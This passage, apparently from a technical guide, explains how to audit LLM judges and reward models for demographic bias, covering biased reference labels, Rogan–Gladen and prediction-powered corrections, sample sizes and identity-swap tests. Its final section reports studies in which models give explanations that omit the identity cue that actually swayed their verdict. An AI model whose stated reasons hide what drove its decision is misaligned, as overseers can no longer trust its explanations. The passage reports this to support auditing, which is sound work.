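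Disciplines are also doubtful as social groups. Song and colleagues reasonably count occupation as a demographic attribute, but their test can't separate bias against a paper's author from bias against its topic. A model that scored physics abstracts low would also give a low score to a physics question from an economist. Nor do the results measure bias by race, gender or dialect. PRISM, the dataset on which Choi and colleagues trained, is closer to what a test of social bias requires because it groups people's preferences by their demographics.

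Narasimhan and colleagues avoid comparing unlike items by forming pairs only within a query, the ranking equivalent of a prompt. They suggest measuring accuracy within each group, then comparing the results, when different people rate different groups. In their example, jazz fans give every jazz track 4 or 5 stars, while critics use the whole scale for classical music. A jazz track with 4 stars may be no better than a classical one with 3, but we can still check whether a system ranks jazz tracks as accurately as classical ones. For the abstracts, an auditor could introduce errors into some of them and count how often, in each discipline, the reward model prefers the original.

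This repair is only partial, because a model that took two points off every physics abstract would still rank those abstracts against each other as accurately as before. To detect a uniform penalty, the auditor needs either items that are identical except for the group or human ratings that put both groups on one scale. Such ratings are difficult to get when the raters disagree.

### Written verdicts

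Comments are harder to audit because there is no number to compare. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation. It described Kelly as "warm and amiable" and Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". Both descriptions are positive, but Joseph's would probably help more in an application for a management job. An LLM judge could give two students the same mark and still praise one for effort and the other for talent.

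Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, sets out a framework for choosing measures that reserves group error rates for classification. For generated text, most of the measures first turn the text into numbers. One is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier scores at 0.5 or more. Another compares the sentiment of outputs for two versions of a prompt that differ only in the identity mentioned:

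gap = average over thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

S and S′ are the sentiment scores for the two versions. The measure is again the area between two cumulative curves, so it also shows a difference without its direction. It depends entirely on the sentiment classifier. If both letters score 0.9 for positivity, the gap between Kelly and Joseph is zero, even if the letters differ in other ways. A toxicity classifier could add its own bias, for instance by scoring harmless feedback on an essay about gay rights as toxic.

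Bouchard also measures how much of the wording two outputs share. For the comments "Clear argument but weak evidence" and "Clear argument with strong evidence", the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in the same order, is "clear argument evidence". That is three of the five words in each comment, so the similarity is 0.6. The score shows that the comments differ, but not which student got the better one. An LLM may also word its feedback differently each time it reads the same essay, so the auditor should compare the similarity between groups with the similarity between repeated runs.

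For feedback on essays, an auditor usually learns more by deciding in advance which features matter, such as whether a comment praises ability, identifies a specific error or suggests an improvement. People who don't know the student's group can then label each comment for these features. Each feature becomes a yes-or-no output, and the auditor can compare how often it appears for each group. If 60% of comments to native speakers suggest a specific improvement and only 40% of comments to second-language students do, the auditor has found a gap in the help students receive, even if their marks are equal. Differences between the groups' essays might explain the gap, as with any form of demographic parity. This approach also can't find differences in features that nobody thought to label.

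## Choosing human reference labels and correcting for the judge's errors

An auditor counts a judge's errors by comparing its labels with human labels, and the people who gave those labels may themselves treat groups unequally. The auditor therefore has to decide whose judgments count as correct. The same human labels can also be used to correct the figures an LLM judge produces when it is used to measure something else.

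### Biased labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that toxicity labels in several widely used datasets correlated with surface markers of African American English. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets tended to call tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate of up to 46% for African American English, and adds that a model may learn to associate dialect with abuse even from perfect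 labels.

Some of the bias came from raters not knowing a tweet's dialect. Raters were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues made them aware of its dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared toxicity ratings with the raters' identities and views. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Perspective's scores for anti-Black language agreed more closely with these raters' ratings than with the others'.

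### How equalized odds can certify a biased judge

*FairBalance* (2021) warns that equalized odds can mislead when the labels are biased. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose raters wrongly label a share e of the acceptable texts as violating. Suppose also that the judge learned everything it knows from raters like these, so it treats a text according to the label they would give it. It will flag the acceptable texts that they label correctly at the measured false positive rate, and those that they mislabel at the measured true positive rate:

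true FPR = (1 − e) × measured FPR + e × measured TPR

Suppose an audit measures a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 85% for posts in both Standard American English and African American English, so equalized odds holds exactly. If the raters wrongly label as toxic 2% of acceptable posts in Standard American English and 15% in African American English, the actual false positive rates are 6.6% and 17.0%.

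*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that equalized odds on imperfect labels guarantees equal true positive rates if label errors are equally common in every group. If they aren't, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds on the imperfect labels but violate it on the correct ones.

The same labels would also make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose there are 1,000 posts in each dialect, of which 100 really violate the rules, and the raters label 118 of the standard English posts and 235 of the African American English posts as violating. A judge that flags exactly the right 100 posts in each set would have a measured false negative rate of 15% for standard English and 57% for African American English. Adjusting the judge to close that gap would make it less accurate.

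Real LLMs probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since they learned from much more than one pool of raters. If the auditor can't get better labels, they can recalculate each gap under a range of assumed label errors and mark where the true gap would have the opposite sign, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does with the COMPAS data. Readers can then see how biased the labels would have to be to overturn the finding.

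### Majority, targeted group or full distribution

Whoever recruits the raters can in effect choose a post's majority label. Suppose 80% of Black raters and 30% of other raters find a certain post offensive. In a pool where one rater in ten is Black, 35% of raters will find it offensive on average, and the majority label will usually be "acceptable". In a pool that is half Black, 55% will find it offensive, and the label will usually be "offensive".

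A majority label works best when raters disagree mainly because of carelessness, as they might about whether a post contains a threat. It gives each text a single label, which is needed to calculate error rates.

Labels from the targeted group are better when outsiders lack the knowledge to judge, as with the reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang studied. For dialect, the author group has that knowledge, so the auditor should recruit people who speak the dialect. Members of a group disagree, so five of them will not settle every case. What offends them may also differ from what a platform's policy forbids.

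The third option is to keep the full distribution of answers for each group. This loses the least information, but it requires several raters from every group for each text, and a platform still has to turn the distribution into a decision. The following ratings from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) are for a profane Reddit comment complaining about laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies.

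| Offensiveness | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, profile of a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and the women have the same average, 2.5, so an audit based on averages would find no difference between them. To compare whole distributions, Occhipinti and colleagues use the earth mover's distance (EMD), the area between the two cumulative curves, measured in steps along the scale. On a five-point scale it can't exceed 4, so they define

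similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

The cumulative shares for the women are 50%, 50%, 75% and 75% at the first four ratings. For Llama with the woman's profile, they are 84%, 97%, 99% and 100%. The differences add up to 1.30, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Without the profile, the similarity is 0.64, so the profile improved the match slightly, though Llama went from rating too severely to rating too leniently.

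### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting raters from every group is expensive, so some researchers use an LLM instead. In sociodemographic prompting, they give the judge a profile, such as "Black woman", and tell it to judge from that point of view. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 open-weight models with 7,210 texts. People whose gender, age, race and education were known had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of work emails or the intimacy of tweets. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings from each group.

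Without a profile, all the base models (those without training to follow instructions) and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap between a model's similarity to White raters and its similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Every model was closest to people with a college degree, and gender made almost no difference.

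Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. The 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, barely changed on average because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Similarity rose for White people and men, and fell by 0.033 for Black people. On offensiveness, it fell by 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 is equivalent to moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction. So a developer who adds a Black profile to represent Black users will, on average, represent them less well than with no profile.

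The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the average for all raters, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the woman's profile raised scores by 0.039. Profiles improved the politeness ratings largely because the models had rated the emails too low and most profiles raised the ratings, whether or not the group in question rated emails higher than average. An auditor who sees a profile improve agreement should therefore check whether it also moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differs from the average.

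These results come from three tasks in English, with about six raters per text. One group's ratings of a single text are therefore very uncertain, and only averages over many texts mean much.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, measured error rates instead. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona from either the targeted group (the in-group) or a majority group (the out-group) and had it label 1,200 short texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities. The table gives the false negative rates for four of the six groups.

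| Targeted group | In-group persona | Out-group persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Muslims | 58.6% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| LGBTQ people | 64.9% | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Women | 59.8% | 68.5% | 45.7% |

Gajewska and colleagues conclude that in-group personas detect hate better than out-group ones. The difference is large for women and LGBTQ people but is only two texts for Black people. The last column matters more for choosing a prompt. With no persona, Gemini missed less hate against all six groups than with either persona, but it wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless texts about Jewish people.

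The study also tested detailed personas, with a biography based on Wikipedia searches. Gemini then missed *more* hate with the in-group persona for three of the six groups. For texts about Black people, it missed 26.7% of the hate with a Black persona and 17.8% with a White one. The reference labels came from crowd workers, not specifically from the targeted groups, so the study can't show whether Gemini with a Muslim persona judges as Muslims do.

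LLMs may be a reasonable choice when the alternative is to ask people outside the group to predict its judgments. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had people predict how men or women would judge a text. They made more errors when predicting the other gender's judgments, particularly when women predicted men's, while an LLM predicted both about equally well. But Occhipinti and colleagues found the smallest default bias for gender, so this result is weak evidence that an LLM could stand in for Black raters.

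### Gaps that the judge creates

Companies and researchers also use LLM judges to measure, for example, how often a chatbot's answers about different groups break its rules. The judge's errors can then be mistaken for differences between the groups.

Let θ be the true violation rate and p the rate that the judge reports. Sensitivity (Se) is another name for the true positive rate, and specificity (Sp) is 1 minus the false positive rate. The judge's flags consist of violations that it catches and acceptable texts that it wrongly flags:

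p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose the true rate is 10% for answers about both group A and group B, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for A but 0.92 for B.

- Group A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
- Group B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

The company would conclude that its chatbot breaks the rules 50% more often when it discusses group B, even though there is no difference.

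A judge with the same error rates for both groups could not create a gap like this, but it would shrink a real one. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, true rates of 10% and 20% would be measured as 13.5% and 22%, so a gap of 10 points would look like 8.5. Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous because, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out, errors tied to the quantity under study can exaggerate a relationship or even reverse it.

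### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the auditor can solve the equation for θ. Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With each group's own specificity, it recovers the truth:

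- Group A: (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 10%
- Group B: (0.162 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.82 = 10%

To save on labels, an auditor might estimate one specificity for both groups. The average is 0.95, and the result is worse than no correction:

- Group A: (0.108 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 6.8%
- Group B: (0.162 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 13.2%

The false gap has grown from 5.4 to 6.4 points. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's J, a measure of test quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags acceptable and violating texts equally often. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both groups' rates and divides both by the same J, which divides the gap between them by J. J is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, so the correction always widens the reported gap, whether or not the gap is real.

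*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real-data example of a shared correction making a comparison worse, though it compares two AI models instead of two social groups. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same Rogan–Gladen correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

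Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. For groups, the auditor should also compare sensitivity and specificity, because equal values of J do not rule out a false gap. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 for one group, but 0.95 and 0.85 for the other. J is 0.80 for both groups, yet if the true rate is 10% in each, the judge would report 18% for the first and 23% for the second.

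*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that overall accuracy cannot replace J. If 3% of texts violate the rules, a judge that passes every text is 97% accurate but has a J of zero.

The correction can also produce impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an LLM that decided whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The judge's specificity was 91 out of 94, so it would call about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar. A reported rate below 3.2% therefore gives a negative estimate, and the researchers set any such estimate to zero.

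### Typos that look like bias

Specificity can differ between groups simply because their texts are typed differently. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested this with 3,822 chatbot responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked stamina. LLM judges decided whether each response favoured one named person, the other, or neither. They counted a response as neutral if the judge chose neither and biased if it chose a person.

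The researchers added typos, used informal spelling, removed punctuation or combined these changes, without altering what the responses said. The table shows how many judgments changed when 30% of words were eligible for a typo.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had judged about 2,110 of the clean responses neutral, and adding typos changed 11% of those judgments to biased. If we treat its clean judgments as correct, typos cut its specificity by 11 percentage points. If 10% of the posts in each of two forums were actually biased, typos in one forum would raise its reported rate of bias by about 10 points. GPT-5.4 changed only 1.6% of its neutral judgments, with no statistically significant difference between its changes from neutral to biased and from biased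 to neutral.

With all kinds of noise combined, the four judges found new bias most often in questions about religion (102 cases) and disability (101), and least often in those about gender (39). Most of these cases came from the weaker judges. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand a whole response to call it neutral, but can pick a side from a single fragment that survives the noise.

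The study measures whether judgments stay the same but not whether they are right. It also did not check whether the person chosen was the one the stereotype would target, and its noise was artificial. Even so, an auditor who plans to correct for a judge's errors should take the labelled sample from the raw texts, because a specificity measured on cleaned-up text could be far too high for the posts the judge will read.

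### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels a large set of texts, and people label a small random sample of the same kind of text, which the judge labels too. The estimate is the judge's rate on the large set minus its average error on the sample:

θ = p − average of (judge's label − human label)

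Suppose the judge flags 16.2% of 10,000 texts about group B. In a sample of 500, the judge flags 78 and people flag 46. The judge's average error is 32/500, or 6.4 points, and subtracting it from 16.2% gives an estimate of 9.8%. The same method works for scores from 1 to 5, since it uses only the average difference between the judge's scores and people's.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

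θ = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in large set − judge's rate in sample)

Here the human rate in the sample is 9.2%, and the judge's rate is 16.2% in the large set and 15.6% in the sample. The estimate is 9.2% with λ = 0, which is the human rate, 9.5% with λ = 0.5, and 9.8% with λ = 1, which is ordinary PPI. The best λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge has labelled far more texts than people have, the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, gives a best λ of about 0.82 for group A and 0.54 for group B in the example above. Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

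PPI and Rogan–Gladen need different kinds of sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI becomes biased when violations are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the target texts. Auditors often cause this mismatch by collecting extra violating texts so that they have enough to study. Suppose a sample for group B contains 250 violating and 250 acceptable texts. The judge misses 25 of the violating texts and wrongly flags 20 of the acceptable ones, so its average error is −1 point, and PPI adjusts the judge's rate from 16.2% to 17.2%. Rogan–Gladen would use the same sample to estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, and would get 10%. However, it assumes those two rates are the same in the sample and the target texts, which the typo results give reason to doubt. For a group audit, the safest design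 is a random sample from each group's own texts, analysed with PPI++.

### How many labels each group needs

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate. When the judge has labelled a very large number of texts, only the human-labelled sample matters:

variance = [(1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and violating texts in the sample. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If the auditor draws each sample at random, this formula and the corresponding ones in Chen and colleagues give the following sample sizes for a margin of ±2 points on the example's true rate of 10%.

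| Method | Labels for group A | Labels for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 860 | 860 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 330 | 1,070 |
| PPI | 270 | 750 |
| PPI++ | 240 | 480 |

The group that the judge is less accurate on needs two to three times as many human labels, so labeling the same number of items in each group would leave group B with the less certain estimate. For group B, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone. If each group's estimate has a margin of error of 2 points, the margin on the gap is 2.8 points, which is small enough to show that the 5.4-point gap in the raw figures is false.

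More judge labels won't make up for too few human ones, because the uncertainty about the judge's errors remains. For Rogan–Gladen, sampling equal numbers of violating and acceptable texts would raise the number of human labels needed for group B from 1,070 to about 1,730, because most of the uncertainty comes from wrong flags on acceptable texts. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten texts of each kind to choose the split between them. That is too few for comparing groups, since ten acceptable texts can't distinguish a specificity of 0.98 from one of 0.92.

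Their paper also mentions a case where about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is not a good rule of thumb. The judge's uncorrected rate there is 30% and its specificity is 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

Sometimes the judge isn't worth using, because human labels alone give a more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven LLM judges they tested with the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, where the correction has the greatest advantage.

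### Separate estimates for separate raters

A corrected rate of 10% means that the chosen raters would have flagged 10% of the texts. If those raters mistake dialect for abuse, both Rogan–Gladen and PPI will reproduce the mistake. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) therefore produces a separate estimate for each rater group instead of assuming a single true value. Its method starts with a random sample of human ratings, uses the raters' demographics to predict for which groups the LLM's errors are largest, and collects more ratings from those groups. It then gives less weight to each rating from an oversampled group so that the estimates stay unbiased.

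They tested it on 1,000 offensiveness ratings, with the average rating from each age group as the target. Over 20 trials, the 95% intervals from GPT-5.2 alone contained the target only 12% of the time, and asking it to adopt a persona raised this to 13%. The intervals from ordinary PPI and the new method both contained the target 95% of the time. Having human ratings mattered much more than the choice of whom to sample. For raters aged 50 and over, the group that GPT-5.2 modelled worst, the average error was 5.2 points with the new method and 5.6 with random sampling. Across all ages, random sampling did better, with an average error of 3.9 points compared with 6.0 for the new method.

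### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for comparing AI models can be used to compare groups with little change. The auditor should state whether the rates are raw or corrected, name the correction method, and say how many labels each group had and whether any groups shared a correction. The auditor should also report each group's sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and the difference in J between groups. For the reasons above, the auditor should also say who the raters were and how their answers were combined.

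If the judge gives probabilities, the auditor can also summarize how well calibrated the judge is for the worst group. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) sorts each group's texts by score and keeps a running total of the human label minus the score. If the total drifts far in one direction, the judge's scores are consistently too high or too low over that range of scores. The drift is divided by the amount expected from chance so that small groups don't look worst merely because they are small.

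When J is low or differs clearly between groups, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for a method that gives a better-looking answer. In the biology comparison, even PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

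## Changing the stated identity and comparing the judgments

An identity swap test changes only the identity named in or attached to a text and compares the judge's answers to the two versions. It needs no human labels, so biased raters can't distort the result. It works whether the judge gives labels, scores, choices or written comments.

Changing the stated identity can also reveal bias that error rates miss. Suppose a court would sentence a defendant to 24 months, and an LLM recommends 22 months when the file describes a man and 26 when it describes a woman. The error is 2 months in both cases, but changing the gender from man to woman adds 4 months to the recommended sentence. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which altered single facts in court cases, counts this pattern as bias without unequal accuracy. Error rates can also catch mistakes that a swap test misses, since an LLM that gives the same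 wrong answer to both versions passes the test.

### Choosing and attaching the cue

The cue is whatever indicates identity to the judge, such as a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement. Swapping it should change only one attribute, which is hard to do. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested LLM judges that assess call-centre staff from transcripts. One of its examples of a gender swap turns "Michael" into "Priya", which also changes the apparent ethnicity. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) avoided this by drawing each new name from a list for the other gender and the same race, so that "Keisha" became "DeShawn". Using a list also keeps the result from depending on the associations of a single name.

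If the cue requires rewriting part of the text, the auditor has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had another LLM compare each rewritten transcript with the original, and dropped any that still failed after three more attempts.

If a judge labels or scores one text at a time, the auditor should send each version in a separate request so that the judge can't compare them. If a judge compares two answers, the auditor attaches identity a to the first answer and identity b to the second, then swaps the identities and asks again, keeping the answers in the same order. The judge picks one of the two answers each time, so there are four possible results.

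| Choice when answer 1 has identity a | Choice when answer 1 has identity b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Answer 1 | No change |
| Answer 2 | Answer 2 | No change |
| Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Change in favour of a |
| Answer 2 | Answer 1 | Change in favour of b |

The auditor should then repeat both requests with the answers in the opposite order. A judge that nearly always picks the first answer will rarely change its choice when the labels change, and could look unbiased for that reason alone. Each pair of answers therefore takes four requests.

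### Net shift and total flips

Two numbers summarize the results:

total flips = share of changes in favour of a + share of changes in favour of b

net shift = share of changes in favour of a − share of changes in favour of b

Suppose changing the stated identity flips 30 of 100 verdicts, 15 in favour of each group. The net shift is zero, so reporting it alone would hide how unstable the verdicts are, but reporting only the 30% would make the judge look prejudiced even though neither group gained overall. An auditor should report both figures and break the net shift down by topic, since opposite preferences on different topics can cancel out.

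For n pairs, the 95% margin on the net shift is approximately

±1.96 × √[(total flips − net shift²) / n]

with both quantities written as proportions. If 10% of verdicts flip and the net shift is close to zero, 100 pairs give a margin of about 6 percentage points. Cutting it to 2 points would take about 960 pairs.

Scores need the same two summaries. Suppose a judge marks five essays from 1 to 5, first as the work of a native speaker and then as the work of a second-language student, and the native speaker's mark is higher by 1, 1, 0, 0 and −1. The average difference is 0.2 points in favour of native speakers, and the average size of the change is 0.6 points. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report only the average size, which they call the mean absolute score difference:

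average over transcripts of |score with identity a − score with identity b|

The average absolute difference between a judge's scores before and after the stated identity is changed can't show which group benefits. It is also above zero for any judge whose scores vary between identical requests, so it means little without a baseline from repeating requests with the identity unchanged.

### How much a judge changes on its own

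To get a baseline, the auditor sends some prompts twice without changing anything. This is necessary even at temperature zero, as Young and Matthews show.

Young and Matthews had five LLMs rate the urgency of emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The 9,346 short patient descriptions came from the records of a Boston hospital. Each had a male and a female version, with invented first names. Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance. When they sent 499 prompts to Gemini 3 Flash twice, only 2 ratings changed.

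They reran only Gemini, but a second check in the study covers all five models. In one condition they removed the name, age and gender from every description and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two versions of each description should then be identical, so any remaining flips must be noise. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating minus the share in which the man did.

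| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips with identity removed | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |

Because every flip rate after the swap is above 5%, Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. This doesn't follow for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which changed their ratings about as often or more often when no gender was present.

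But DeepSeek's net shift is strong evidence of bias. Noise should push ratings equally in both directions, and it did when identity was removed. After the gender swap, 2.15 ratings went against the woman for each one that went against the man (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44). As a further control, swapping one name for another of the same gender and race flipped 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, almost evenly in both directions. Comparing only total flips with the baseline would have missed the bias in DeepSeek, the most biased model in the study.

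DeepSeek would also have passed a demographic parity check. The share of patients it placed in the two most urgent levels differed between women and men by only 2.4 percentage points, which Young and Matthews had classed in advance as acceptable. Much of the bias was in chest pain cases, where 91 flips went against the woman and 10 against the man.

A baseline applies only to the prompt and model it was measured with. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 Nano to ignore demographics, its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews describe this as greater sensitivity to gender, but without a rerun under the new prompt, we can't tell whether most of the rise is noise. The net direction of the flips did change, though, to a shift of about 4 points against men.

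Results for newer models are more reassuring. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented decisions in ten fields such as hiring, lending and content moderation. As a baseline, it used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant", and about 5% of decisions flipped. Changing names, such as "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", or stated demographics flipped only 2.2% on average. However, these rates don't show which groups the flips favored, and each model saw only about 100 identity swaps, too few to rule out a small bias.

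### Labels for the author of an answer

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the comparison version of the test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added invented labels for the two texts. Some labels said what kind of author wrote the text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". Others gave the date (1950 or 2025) or described the author as old or young, male or female, Black or White, educated or uneducated. The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason.

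The table gives the net shifts, in percentage points, for four of the judges on the stories. A positive number means a shift in favour of the first label in the row.

| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 71 |
| Human or LLM | 16 | 7 | 11 | 25 |
| Educated or uneducated | 8 | 19 | 46 | 65 |
| Old or young author | 8 | 7 | 15 | 29 |
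| Male or female | −2 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Black or White | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The largest shift in the study was 74 points, for Qwen3 235B choosing between stories by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. At least 74 of its 100 choices therefore depended on an invented label. Shifts were smaller on the factual questions, averaging 18 points in size compared with 23 for the stories. This may be because a judge can also consider whether a factual answer is correct.

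Across all six judges and both datasets, the gender shifts ran from −6 to +4, but these figures can't support Marioriyad and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are effectively insensitive to the author's gender. They define the "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of judgments that change when the labels are exchanged, which counts every flip. But in the captions of their results tables, they define it as the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two arrangements of labels, which is the net shift. The negative values confirm that the tables report the net shift, because a proportion can't be negative. A judge with a gender shift of zero might have changed no verdicts, or 15 in each direction.

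The gender results are imprecise even as measures of net shift. If 10% of verdicts flipped, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a judge with a measured shift of zero could still favour one gender by several points. The ethnicity results are uncertain for the same reason. Llama's 8-point shift towards Black authors would be statistically significant if 10% of its verdicts flipped, but not if 20% did, and the study doesn't report how many flipped. The researchers also didn't rerun unchanged prompts.

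The effects of education and date are far larger than chance could explain. But the six judges are from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. An auditor can reuse the method, but a current judge may not have the same biases. Basu and Chakraborty found that status labels still affect newer models' decisions. Changing the prestige of a source or credential flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, and 22.6% in finance.

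### Reasons that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also counted how often a judge's stated reason mentioned the label, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. When choosing between stories, GPT-4o, Llama and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, although it shifted Claude's choices by 71 points, and no judge mentioned the author's age. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed both biases.

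This rate counts all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, where there was nothing to acknowledge. It would be more informative to count only the explanations for changed verdicts. For Qwen3's choices by education, at most 18% of those explanations mentioned the label. Education appeared in 26 of all 200 explanations (13%), and at least 74 pairs changed, which account for at least 148 explanations. The 18% limit assumes that all 26 mentions were among those 148.

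Mentioning the author's ethnicity in an explanation doesn't prove that it influenced the judgment. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned it in 46% of its explanations but had a net shift of −3, and Gemma 3 mentioned it in 25% but had a net shift of 0.

Other research has similar findings. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) summarizes work by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues. Turpin and colleagues found that models often justify an answer driven by a stereotype without mentioning the feature that influenced it, even when they write out their reasoning before answering. Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depend on the written reasoning varies by task and often falls in larger models.

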